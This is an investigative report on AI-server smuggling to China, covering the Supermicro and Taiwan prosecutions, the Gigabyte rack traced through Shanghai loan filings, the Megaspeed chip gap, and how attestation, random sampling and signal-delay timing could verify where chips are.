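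Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give this as the value of the smuggled goods. The only diversion figure in the department's account is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites another case, a smuggler's order for servers with 2,400 H100 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, enough for some 6,000 eight-chip servers. CNAS's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If most of Company-1's purchases went to China, this one buyer accounted for a substantial part of the trade.

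Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who identified Company-1 as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and said the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the end customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing when Quartz (2026) covered the story. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON.

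### How the audits failed

Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to a summary of the indictment in Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

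According to the indictment, as reported in Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun once took photos and videos of the replicas for the auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Replicas also stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the buyer said. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared for it by unpacking some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the replicas in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. During the inspection Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that had already gone to China, according to the indictment as reported in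 AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Thousands of AI servers in boxes in a warehouse should have looked odd in any case, because the servers lose value quickly and a company that has spent billions on them would normally want them earning money. The delay might have an innocent explanation, such as a data centre that is behind schedule, but it is a reason to ask when the servers will be switched on.

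Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and it dismissed several employees after an internal investigation (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*).

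### Copied numbers in 2024

Smugglers had been tampering with serial numbers for at least a year before the December visit. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling told the news site The Information that they had got past Supermicro's recent inspections, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*.

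Smugglers and a person close to Supermicro said that some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers bought from the company and attached them to other servers. In some cases, they said, smugglers had also altered the number that the server's operating system displays, so an inspector who compared it with the sticker would have found that they matched. These accounts are weaker evidence than court documents, but the December 2025 footage makes them easier to believe.

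### Taiwan: an inspection before the sale

In Taiwan the alleged deception came earlier, before Supermicro had agreed to sell. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the export of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They charged a ninth person in a related case over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). The defendants include two Supermicro employees and an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, who is not the Chang in the American case.

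Supermicro's Taiwan office sold such servers only to customers on an approved list, and orders of about eight or more required a visit to the customer's site. The buyer was a company called Flying Tiger. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), prosecutors say the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee showed a data centre to colleagues who did not know about the plan, and hid from them that Flying Tiger had not rented enough room in it. The site also had too little power and network capacity for 130 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The manager still recorded the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

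Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The Next Web puts the price of a B300 server in China at about $1 million, nearly double the American price, so the markup on the 74 servers would have been around $35 million.

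Hardware identifiers could not have helped at the site visit because the servers had not yet been delivered. The colleagues instead needed an engineer and a copy of the lease. An eight-chip B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Smugglers can forge a lease between two companies they control, but an electricity supplier has no stake in the scheme and knows how much power it has agreed to deliver. An inspector could also have asked the data centre's owner, without Flying Tiger present, how many racks its customer rented.

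### What exposed the schemes

No public document explains what first led American investigators to Company-1, and I have found no evidence that a serial number did. The department's account draws on camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages about quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team. The size of the orders had made that team suspicious earlier, but its managers allegedly overrode it.

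Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities in Taiwan led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors have not contradicted the company's account. The case was becoming public by May, when a court let prosecutors detain three men suspected of forging export documents, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. In the 2024 reports, the smugglers described their own methods to a journalist.

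A seller can sometimes stop a diversion without relying on marks on the hardware. In another Department of Justice case, a buyer ordered servers in October 2023 for a supposed Thai customer. In early 2024, the maker of the chips for 600 of those servers tried to verify the customer and could not, and the sale fell through. The same buyer then ordered 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the end user. That sale also failed. Checking whether a customer exists and has somewhere to put the machines takes little effort compared with looking for the machines in China.

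Conspiring to violate American export controls carries up to 20 years in prison in the United States. Breaking American chip rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, as The Korea Times (2026) noted, so prosecutors there relied on forgery and breach of trust, and are seeking five years for four of the nine defendants. In response to the case, Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list. That should make the list harder to abuse, but it probably also hurt honest companies.

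### Five kinds of identifier

An inspector who reaches the right warehouse still has to decide which identifiers to trust. Those on an AI server range from a label that someone can move with a hair dryer to a secret that never leaves the chip.

| Identifier | Who holds the matching record | Does it follow a resold chip? | What the inspector must do | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Server maker | No, it is on the case or box | Read it | Move or copy it |
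| Server serial number | Server maker | No, it belongs to the server | Start the server, or query its management controller | Rewrite it |
| Chip serial number readable by software | Nvidia, and the server maker that fitted the chip | Yes | Start the server and run a command | Alter the software that reports it |
| Number fused into the die | The factory that made the chip, probably Nvidia too | Yes | Connect an adapter to the chip's test pins | Build a device that repeats it |
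| Secret key | Nvidia, which holds the matching public key | Yes | Start the server and send a random challenge | Forward the challenge to the real chip |

A serial number sticker links a server to a sales record, but it is useful mainly when the people handling the server are honest. The number is also stored in the server's firmware, the basic software on its circuit boards. Service staff must be able to write it there when they replace a board, so anyone with the same tools can write a false one. Even a genuine number stays with the server if a smuggler removes the accelerators.

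Nvidia's management software shows a serial number and a second unique code for each accelerator. Both stay with the accelerator when it moves to another server, so they are better than a server's serial number for tracing resale. But the software runs on the host's computer, and a host with a competent programmer can make it display the numbers on the inspector's list.

The fused number is much harder to change. nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes a standard version called the electronic chip ID. While the chip is still part of a silicon wafer, the factory blows microscopic fuses to record the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read the number through a few test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Nobody can restore a blown fuse. A smuggler could spoil the number by blowing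 more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam, which leaves traces a laboratory can find.

However, a fused number can be easy to imitate even though it is hard to change, because it is not secret. Before shipping the real chip to China, a smuggler could read its number and program a cheap microcontroller to output the same number from the test pins of a replica. Fused numbers are therefore strong evidence of the identity of a chip that turns up in the wrong place, because the person who diverted it cannot easily disguise it. They are weaker evidence that a chip is still in the right place, which the December visit was meant to establish.

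### Attestation

A secret key solves the copying problem. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps or certifies a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip signs messages with the secret key without ever revealing it. The check, called attestation, has four steps:

1. The inspector's laptop generates a new random number, the challenge.
2. The laptop sends the challenge to the chip.
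3. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The laptop checks the signature with the chip's public key and checks that the manufacturer has vouched for that key.

A recording of an earlier reply won't work because each challenge is new, and a non-working replica cannot reply at all. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the H100, so that customers who rent computing power can confirm a chip is genuine before sending it confidential data. Inspectors could use the same function without waiting for new hardware.

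Attestation also depends less on the auditor's honesty. The alleged American and Taiwanese schemes both relied on insiders who reported that a check had gone well. If the Commerce Department sent the challenge and received the signed reply, a friendly auditor could not invent the result, but could still misreport where the servers were.

The most serious weakness is that the reply proves only that the genuine chip received the challenge. If the chip is in Shenzhen, a replica in Bangkok could contain a small networked computer that forwards the challenge to the real chip and returns its signed reply in a fraction of a second. The inspector can reduce this risk by disconnecting the server from everything except power and the laptop, though a hidden mobile modem might still connect. The inspector can also measure the delay, since a distant chip takes longer to answer. A smuggler might also extract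 the secret key from a chip in a laboratory, but would have to repeat the work for every chip, because each has a different key.

The practical difficulty is that a server has to be running before an inspector can query it. The inspector has to have a boxed server unpacked, connected to a supply of around ten kilowatts and started up, which takes far longer than reading a label. If the warehouse has no such supply, the inspector can have a few servers taken somewhere that has one and stay with them on the way.

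### Sixty servers

As with rifles, inspectors do not need to test every server. If 5 percent of a fleet is missing or replaced by replicas, a random sample of 60 servers from the seller's list has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one missing or fake server.

The size of the fleet matters very little. Sixty servers give about 95 percent whether the fleet has 1,000 or 6,000, and in a small fleet the chance is slightly higher, because the inspector never draws the same server twice. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

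| Share missing or false | Servers to test for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The scheme that prosecutors describe would have been easy to detect by sampling. Even if only half of Company-1's servers had gone to China, an inspector who started up five chosen at random would probably have exposed it.

These figures hold only if the test always recognises a replica. If it recognises only half of them, the chance that a sample of 60 reveals a 5 percent loss falls from 95 to 78 percent (1 − 0.975⁶⁰). If the inspector reads only stickers and the smugglers have copied them well, the chance is zero whatever the sample size.

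The calculation also fails if the host picks the sample. A buyer with 1,000 servers on its books that has sent 940 to China can present the remaining 60, all genuine, and every one will pass every test. The inspector learns only that the buyer has at least 60 servers. A host who controls only part of the choice can do nearly as well. It can say that one hall is closed for maintenance, which limits the sample to the open halls, and list the missing servers as being in the closed one.

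For the same reason, the inspector has to choose serial numbers from the seller's list rather than from the machines on show. Auditors in Afghanistan did this when they searched for missing weapons. The inspector should draw the numbers after arriving, because several days' notice lets the host borrow servers from another company. The preparations in December 2025 show that Company-1's side knew a visit was coming.

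Software can send a challenge to every chip in a running data centre within minutes, so inspectors don't need to sample the replies. Sampling still helps with the slower job of confirming that the machine that replied is the one in front of the inspector.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which makes these visits, has little money for them. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the bureau's annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls. The bureau has since received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. Testing a few servers thoroughly is a better use of inspectors' time than photographing many labels.

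### A register of chips

All of these checks depend on a list of which chips exist and who should have them, but sellers' records usually stop at the first buyers. CNAS proposed that the bureau require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, which would in effect create a register. CNAS said the bureau could do this under its existing powers. An inspector could then draw a sample from the register without asking the buyer or the seller for a list.

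nacicankaya points to Taiwanese investigations into the theft of secrets from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and suggests that a similar insider could delete production records to hide smuggled chips. To guard against this, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a fingerprint of the records. TSMC would run each chip's number through a function that turns any data into a short code, then repeatedly combine the codes in pairs until only one remained. It would publish only that final code. If anyone later removed or changed an entry, the recalculated code would no longer match the published one.

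Publishing the code costs almost nothing and reveals no chip numbers. The code does not prove that the records were complete when TSMC published it, and it contains no information about where any chip went. TSMC very plausibly still has a suitable archive, but that is an inference.

That would require each new owner to register the purchase. Company-1 would have registered its servers and then not reported sending them to China, just as an American who sells a gun privately to a trafficker leaves no record. If any of those chips surfaced in China, the register would still list Company-1 as their last lawful owner. That would help an investigator who had a chip or a legible photograph of its serial number, but outsiders seldom get that close to smuggled hardware. An Nvidia rack that turned up in Shanghai is one of the few exceptions.

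## Megaspeed and the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai

In November 2026 a Chinese bank filed papers for a loan that a Shanghai company had secured on an Nvidia rack. Sending such a rack to China requires an American licence. The papers gave the rack's serial number, and three days after the first news report the manufacturer matched it to a delivery in Malaysia. American investigators have meanwhile spent about two years on the much larger question of whether chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, imported into Southeast Asia have gone on to China.

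### From a loan back to a delivery

The rack is a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet about two metres tall that joins 72 Blackwell chips and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. According to Bloomberg's report, also published by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Shanghai Shuoyao offered the rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. A filing placed the rack at a Shanghai data centre, the Yangtze River Delta Project.

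Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, had made the rack. Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer, citing company policy, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). On 30 November, as its shares fell nearly 6 percent, a spokesperson told reporters that the company had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer and a shipment in late 2025. Gigabyte could not explain how the equipment had reached Shanghai and said it did not belong there, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). A less definite account from the news agency AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), said Gigabyte was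 still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one sent to the Malaysian customer.

Gigabyte also said the rack was a sample and had the export licence required for Malaysia. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) points out that Gigabyte has not published the licence, and the reports do not make clear which government issued it. A licence for Malaysia would not have covered a later move to China.

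| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte built a rack with this number | Public warranty database | Proved |
| Gigabyte delivered it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 | Gigabyte's statement about its own records | Inferred, fairly safely |
| A licence covered the delivery to Malaysia | Gigabyte's word only | Unknown |
| A licence covered the move to China | The US does not authorise Blackwell exports to China | Inferred that none existed |
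| Someone moved the rack from Malaysia to China | The delivery and the loan filing together | Inferred; who, when and how unknown |
| The rack is in the Shanghai data centre | Loan filing; no published photograph or visit | Inferred |
| It still holds its 72 chips | The model that the serial number belongs to | Inferred |
| Megaspeed sent it there | Bloomberg says it has no evidence of this | Unknown |

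The filing is good evidence, but a borrower could pledge a rack that does not exist by copying a real one's number. Smugglers allegedly copied server numbers to fool Supermicro's inspectors. But a bank lending $14 million has an obvious reason to check, so I think the rack is very probably there.

The loan is oddly large for 72 chips. According to figures in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Malaysian trade records valued chips of the same model at about $45,000 each in late 2025. At that price the 72 chips are worth about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. Smuggled servers can sell in China for nearly double their American price, but doubling the value would still leave more than half the loan uncovered. The bank probably had other security, perhaps including more equipment.

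The trace stopped at the Malaysian customer. Like Bulgaria in the case of the Ramadi missile, Gigabyte gave an answer that cleared it of blame, and the party that could explain the diversion has not spoken publicly. Gigabyte knows the customer's name and believes it made further small shipments to the same customer after the rack. It said it would halt shipments if it found that the customer had broken their agreement. On 30 November it also said that no American official or Taiwanese prosecutor had contacted it.

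### Why the loan records gave it away

A lender that accepts machines as security has to stop the borrower from pledging them to someone else, so it registers its claim, with a description of the machines, where other lenders can look. If the borrower defaults, a precise description also helps the lender prove which machines it can take.

Export records, by contrast, show where the exporter declares the goods are going, and nobody adds an entry when they leave that country a month later. Whoever moved the rack to China had good reason to hide this from Washington, but its new owner had much less reason to hide it from a bank in Shanghai. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Some of the lenders were close to the state. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with Blackwell chips at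 the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

Reuters had reported on the same kind of records two days before Bloomberg, after examining dozens of filings in a credit registry of China's central bank that tracks equipment used to secure loans and leases. Reuters found that companies with ties to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed, had raised money against up to 764 AI servers and modules valued at $270 million (*Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, The Korea Times, 2026). The total apparently combines 512 servers from five leasing deals in 2024 with 252 modules that one company pledged for a $70 million loan in April 2026.

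Reuters warned that the records did not establish that the servers contained banned chips, or when and how the equipment had entered China. The record of one deal, for example, described 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and a combined computing power of 989 PFLOPs, or 989 million billion calculations per second. That is 0.97 PFLOPs per chip, close to the 0.99 that Nvidia gives for an H100 at a common level of precision. But Nvidia gives the same figure for the H800, which it could lawfully sell in China until late 2023, so the description fits a legal H800 as well as a smuggled H100.

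The inventory for the Shanghai site also listed more than 10,000 Nvidia networking cards. H100 servers typically use one card of this type per accelerator, so that would be enough for about 10,000 accelerators, while 764 eight-chip servers would hold only about 6,000. Some cards may have been spares or meant for other machines, but the site may well have had more servers than the loan records describe.

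On 2 December the New York Times reported that nearly 400 servers with restricted chips had gone to companies in Shanghai, Anhui province and Inner Mongolia with ties to Alice Huang. The filings never named Nvidia and described the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". But they listed serial numbers, which helped the reporters identify the chips by checking records on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte. According to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), the version of the article in The Straits Times, 28 of the servers had Blackwell chips and most of the others had H100s or H200s.

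An H200 found in China is weaker evidence of diversion since the United States began allowing sales of that chip to China in December 2025, although many of the filings date from before the change. Supermicro said it did not do business with the companies, and Gigabyte asked to see the records. Both responses are consistent with sales through a chain of resellers.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval as a customer within four days and became its largest in Southeast Asia, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's staff had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, roughly 50,000 (37 percent) fewer.

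As with the American rifles in Iraq, the gap is the difference between two counts. The chips could have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

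Stanciuc reports a second discrepancy of the same size. Nvidia told American officials how many chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nobody has confirmed that these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia's visitors could have found everything on their list because the list was incomplete. American inspectors in Afghanistan had a similar problem when they relied on an inventory the police had drawn up for their visit.

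The reported end of sales is also hard to interpret. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia says the ban is still in place, except for parts and replacements that Commerce has allowed.

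Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. A server maker may have filled an existing order with chips it already had, but Nvidia began shipping the GB300 in volume only around the middle of 2025. So the chips probably left Nvidia shortly before the ban or after it, and reached Megaspeed through another company. Nvidia could have enforced its ban on direct sales without controlling what its partners sold.

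Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told it did not. That exchange may have taken place before June. If it took place later, it is strange that Nvidia did not mention the ban, which was already five months old when it spoke to Bloomberg. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

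The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore have been investigating suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and possibly onward from there. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company.

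On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, on its trade blacklist. It cited a significant risk that Megaspeed was involved in diverting chips. Sellers now need a licence to supply these companies with goods covered by American export rules. The requirement also covers server makers that Nvidia's own ban may have missed, but it came 17 months after that ban and cannot recover anything already shipped.

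Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously", has cooperated with the American authorities, and has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could settle the question if the auditors start from customs entries and the server makers' serial-number lists, not Megaspeed's own register, and then query the chips in running machines. Starting from the register could repeat Nvidia's possible mistake.

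The evidence tying Megaspeed to the Shanghai rack is thin. Its Indonesian subsidiary bought Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. But Gigabyte says the Malaysian buyer accounts for a small share of its revenue, and Shanghai Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The link to the second borrower is closer. The Chinese outlet Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Shanghai Kezhan.

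### One rack in 660,000 H100-equivalents

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (a 90 percent range). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. These figures cover only chips that physically entered the country, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

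The estimate blends two calculations. One adds up the allegations in indictments and news reports, a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations are false or exaggerated, then raises it because most smuggling goes undetected. It makes these adjustments with a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity.

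A simplified calculation gives a similar result. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, so I use the midpoint, three-quarters. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that no chips were diverted, and I use half. Adding 30,000 from other cases gives about 191,000. If 80 percent of that is accurate and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's median for this calculation is 530,000.

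The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI based its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but not evidence about chips.

The other calculation starts from sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor, which gives a median of 700,000. The two results support each other somewhat, but each range is so wide that they would overlap even if one were wrong by a factor of two.

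Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s. If this also holds for the chips in the GB300, the Shanghai rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s. That is 0.03 percent of the median estimate, 0.06 percent of the low estimate and 0.01 percent of the high one. The rack might not belong in the total, since it left Gigabyte in late 2025 and could have reached China in 2026.

The servers that the New York Times identified account for a larger share. If each held eight chips, they come to roughly 3,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 percent of the median estimate, while ATF traced about 5.6 percent of the estimated flow of American guns into Mexico. Both percentages depend on a guess about the total size of the trade, but the difference is large enough that even sizable errors in those guesses would not erase it.

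Megaspeed matters far more to the estimate than the rack does. Its 50,000 missing chips make up almost two-fifths of the alleged total that Epoch AI added up. If the company's inventory accounted for all of them, that total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate's median would presumably fall too.

### Once borrowers know

Borrowers can make loan records much less useful by describing the machines vaguely, and some already do. Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, offered AI servers as collateral and submitted redacted invoices to a credit agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Most of the invoices described the servers only in generic terms, but Bloomberg found two, from May and June 2025, that were more specific.

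Vague descriptions of collateral can hurt lenders. If a company owns 512 identical servers and pledges 128 to each of four banks, no bank can tell which servers are pledged to it unless someone has recorded the serial numbers. However, the bank and the borrower could list those numbers in a private contract and put only a general description in the registry. This would cost them almost nothing, so I expect serial numbers to become rarer in new filings fairly soon. China's government could also restrict who may search the registry.

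Outsiders could also lose access to the makers' records. Reporters were able to identify the machines because Gigabyte and Supermicro let anyone look up a serial number, a service meant for customers. The fall in Gigabyte's share price gives it a reason to put that service behind a login, and outsiders would then need the company's help to identify its machines.

The older filings are still useful to anyone who has kept copies. Server makers could learn more from them than journalists can, because they know which customer first received each machine. Gigabyte or Supermicro could check every number in the filings against its sales records and ask each customer what happened to the machines. The Commerce Department could ask them to do this.

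Owners may also have to reveal a serial number when they insure a rack or need a part only the maker can supply. These records are mostly private, and an owner with access to Chinese repairers can avoid creating some of them. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. This tracking would not depend on an owner needing a loan.

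## Checking where a chip is: signal delay and the Chip Security Act

The loan filings from Shanghai exposed the Gigabyte rack by accident, about a year after it left the factory. Routine checks could locate chips without relying on such accidents. The method that has drawn the most attention is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. The delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Nvidia uses such timing in its own software. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to mandate some means of detecting diverted chips.

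### How a delay limits a distance

The method times attestation, in which a chip proves that it holds its own secret key by sending a signed reply. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known position, sends the chip a new random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. If the signature is genuine, the verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

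Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. That area includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra but no part of China. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't run in straight lines.

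Part of the 5 milliseconds is spent signing the number and passing it through network equipment. The verifier doesn't need to know how much, because counting the whole delay as travel time only makes the circle too large, and the chip is still inside it. A cautious verifier would also allow for microwave links and satellite lasers, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second. That increases the radius of the 5-millisecond circle to 750 kilometres and cuts the minimum reply time from Shanghai to about 25 milliseconds, but a 5-millisecond reply still rules out China.

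The chip's owner controls the network around it but can use that control only to slow the reply. Routing the signal through London, or holding it in a queue, enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply places the chip near the landmark, but a slow reply shows very little, since the chip may be far away or its owner may be stalling. A sensible rule would therefore require each chip to prove that it is near its approved site. Looking for signs that a chip is in China would work much less well, because a smuggler could obscure them by adding delay.

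Timing the response also exposes the relay trick that weakens ordinary attestation. If a replica in Singapore forwarded the challenge to the real chip in Shanghai, the round trip between them would take at least 38 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers might shorten the delay by leasing dark fibre (unused cable) for themselves. This can work if the verifier bases its limit on ordinary internet times. Suppose normal traffic between Shanghai and Singapore takes 80 milliseconds and the verifier accepts anything under 60. A private line that takes 45 would pass. No private line can be faster than the physical minimum, so setting the limit there prevents this.

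How strict the limit has to be depends on how close the approved site is to China:

| Landmark beside the approved site | Chinese city | Approximate distance | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |
| Bangkok | Kunming | 1,300 km | 13 ms |
| Hanoi | Nanning | 320 km | 3.2 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 2.5 ms |

If a chip replies to a verifier in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the verifier can be confident that the chip is not in mainland China. If the verifier is in Taipei, a chip that replies with the same delay could be as far away as Fuzhou or Shanghai.

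Satellite navigation is a poor way to check where a chip is because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

### Measurements so far

Alpay and Alpay tested the timing on rented machines, using only the access any paying customer has. Most of their landmarks came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions.

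The first attempt, on a machine advertised as being in Sofia, used 30 landmarks and ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including Tokyo and New York, but not Reykjavik. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. Measuring from many more probes towards the machine worked much better. For a machine with a B200, a Blackwell chip, 168 probes gave an estimate within 44 kilometres of the advertised data centre. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 kilometres from it. For an older V100, the tightest circle had a radius of 298 kilometres, and the estimate was within 270 kilometres of the declared site. Both sets of measurements excluded all 11 false locations.

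The accuracy therefore depends mainly on how near the closest honest landmark is. The landmarks also have to be where the verifier thinks they are. In the B200 test, a 169th probe reported a reply so fast that its registered position had to be wrong, and the researchers discarded it because it disagreed with all the others. A verifier with only a few landmarks might not notice such an error. If a landmark registered in Singapore were actually in Shanghai, chips smuggled to Shanghai could appear to be in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an attacker who took control of a landmark could get the same result. None of the hosts in these tests had any reason to cheat, so the results show how precise the method is but not how well it resists attack.

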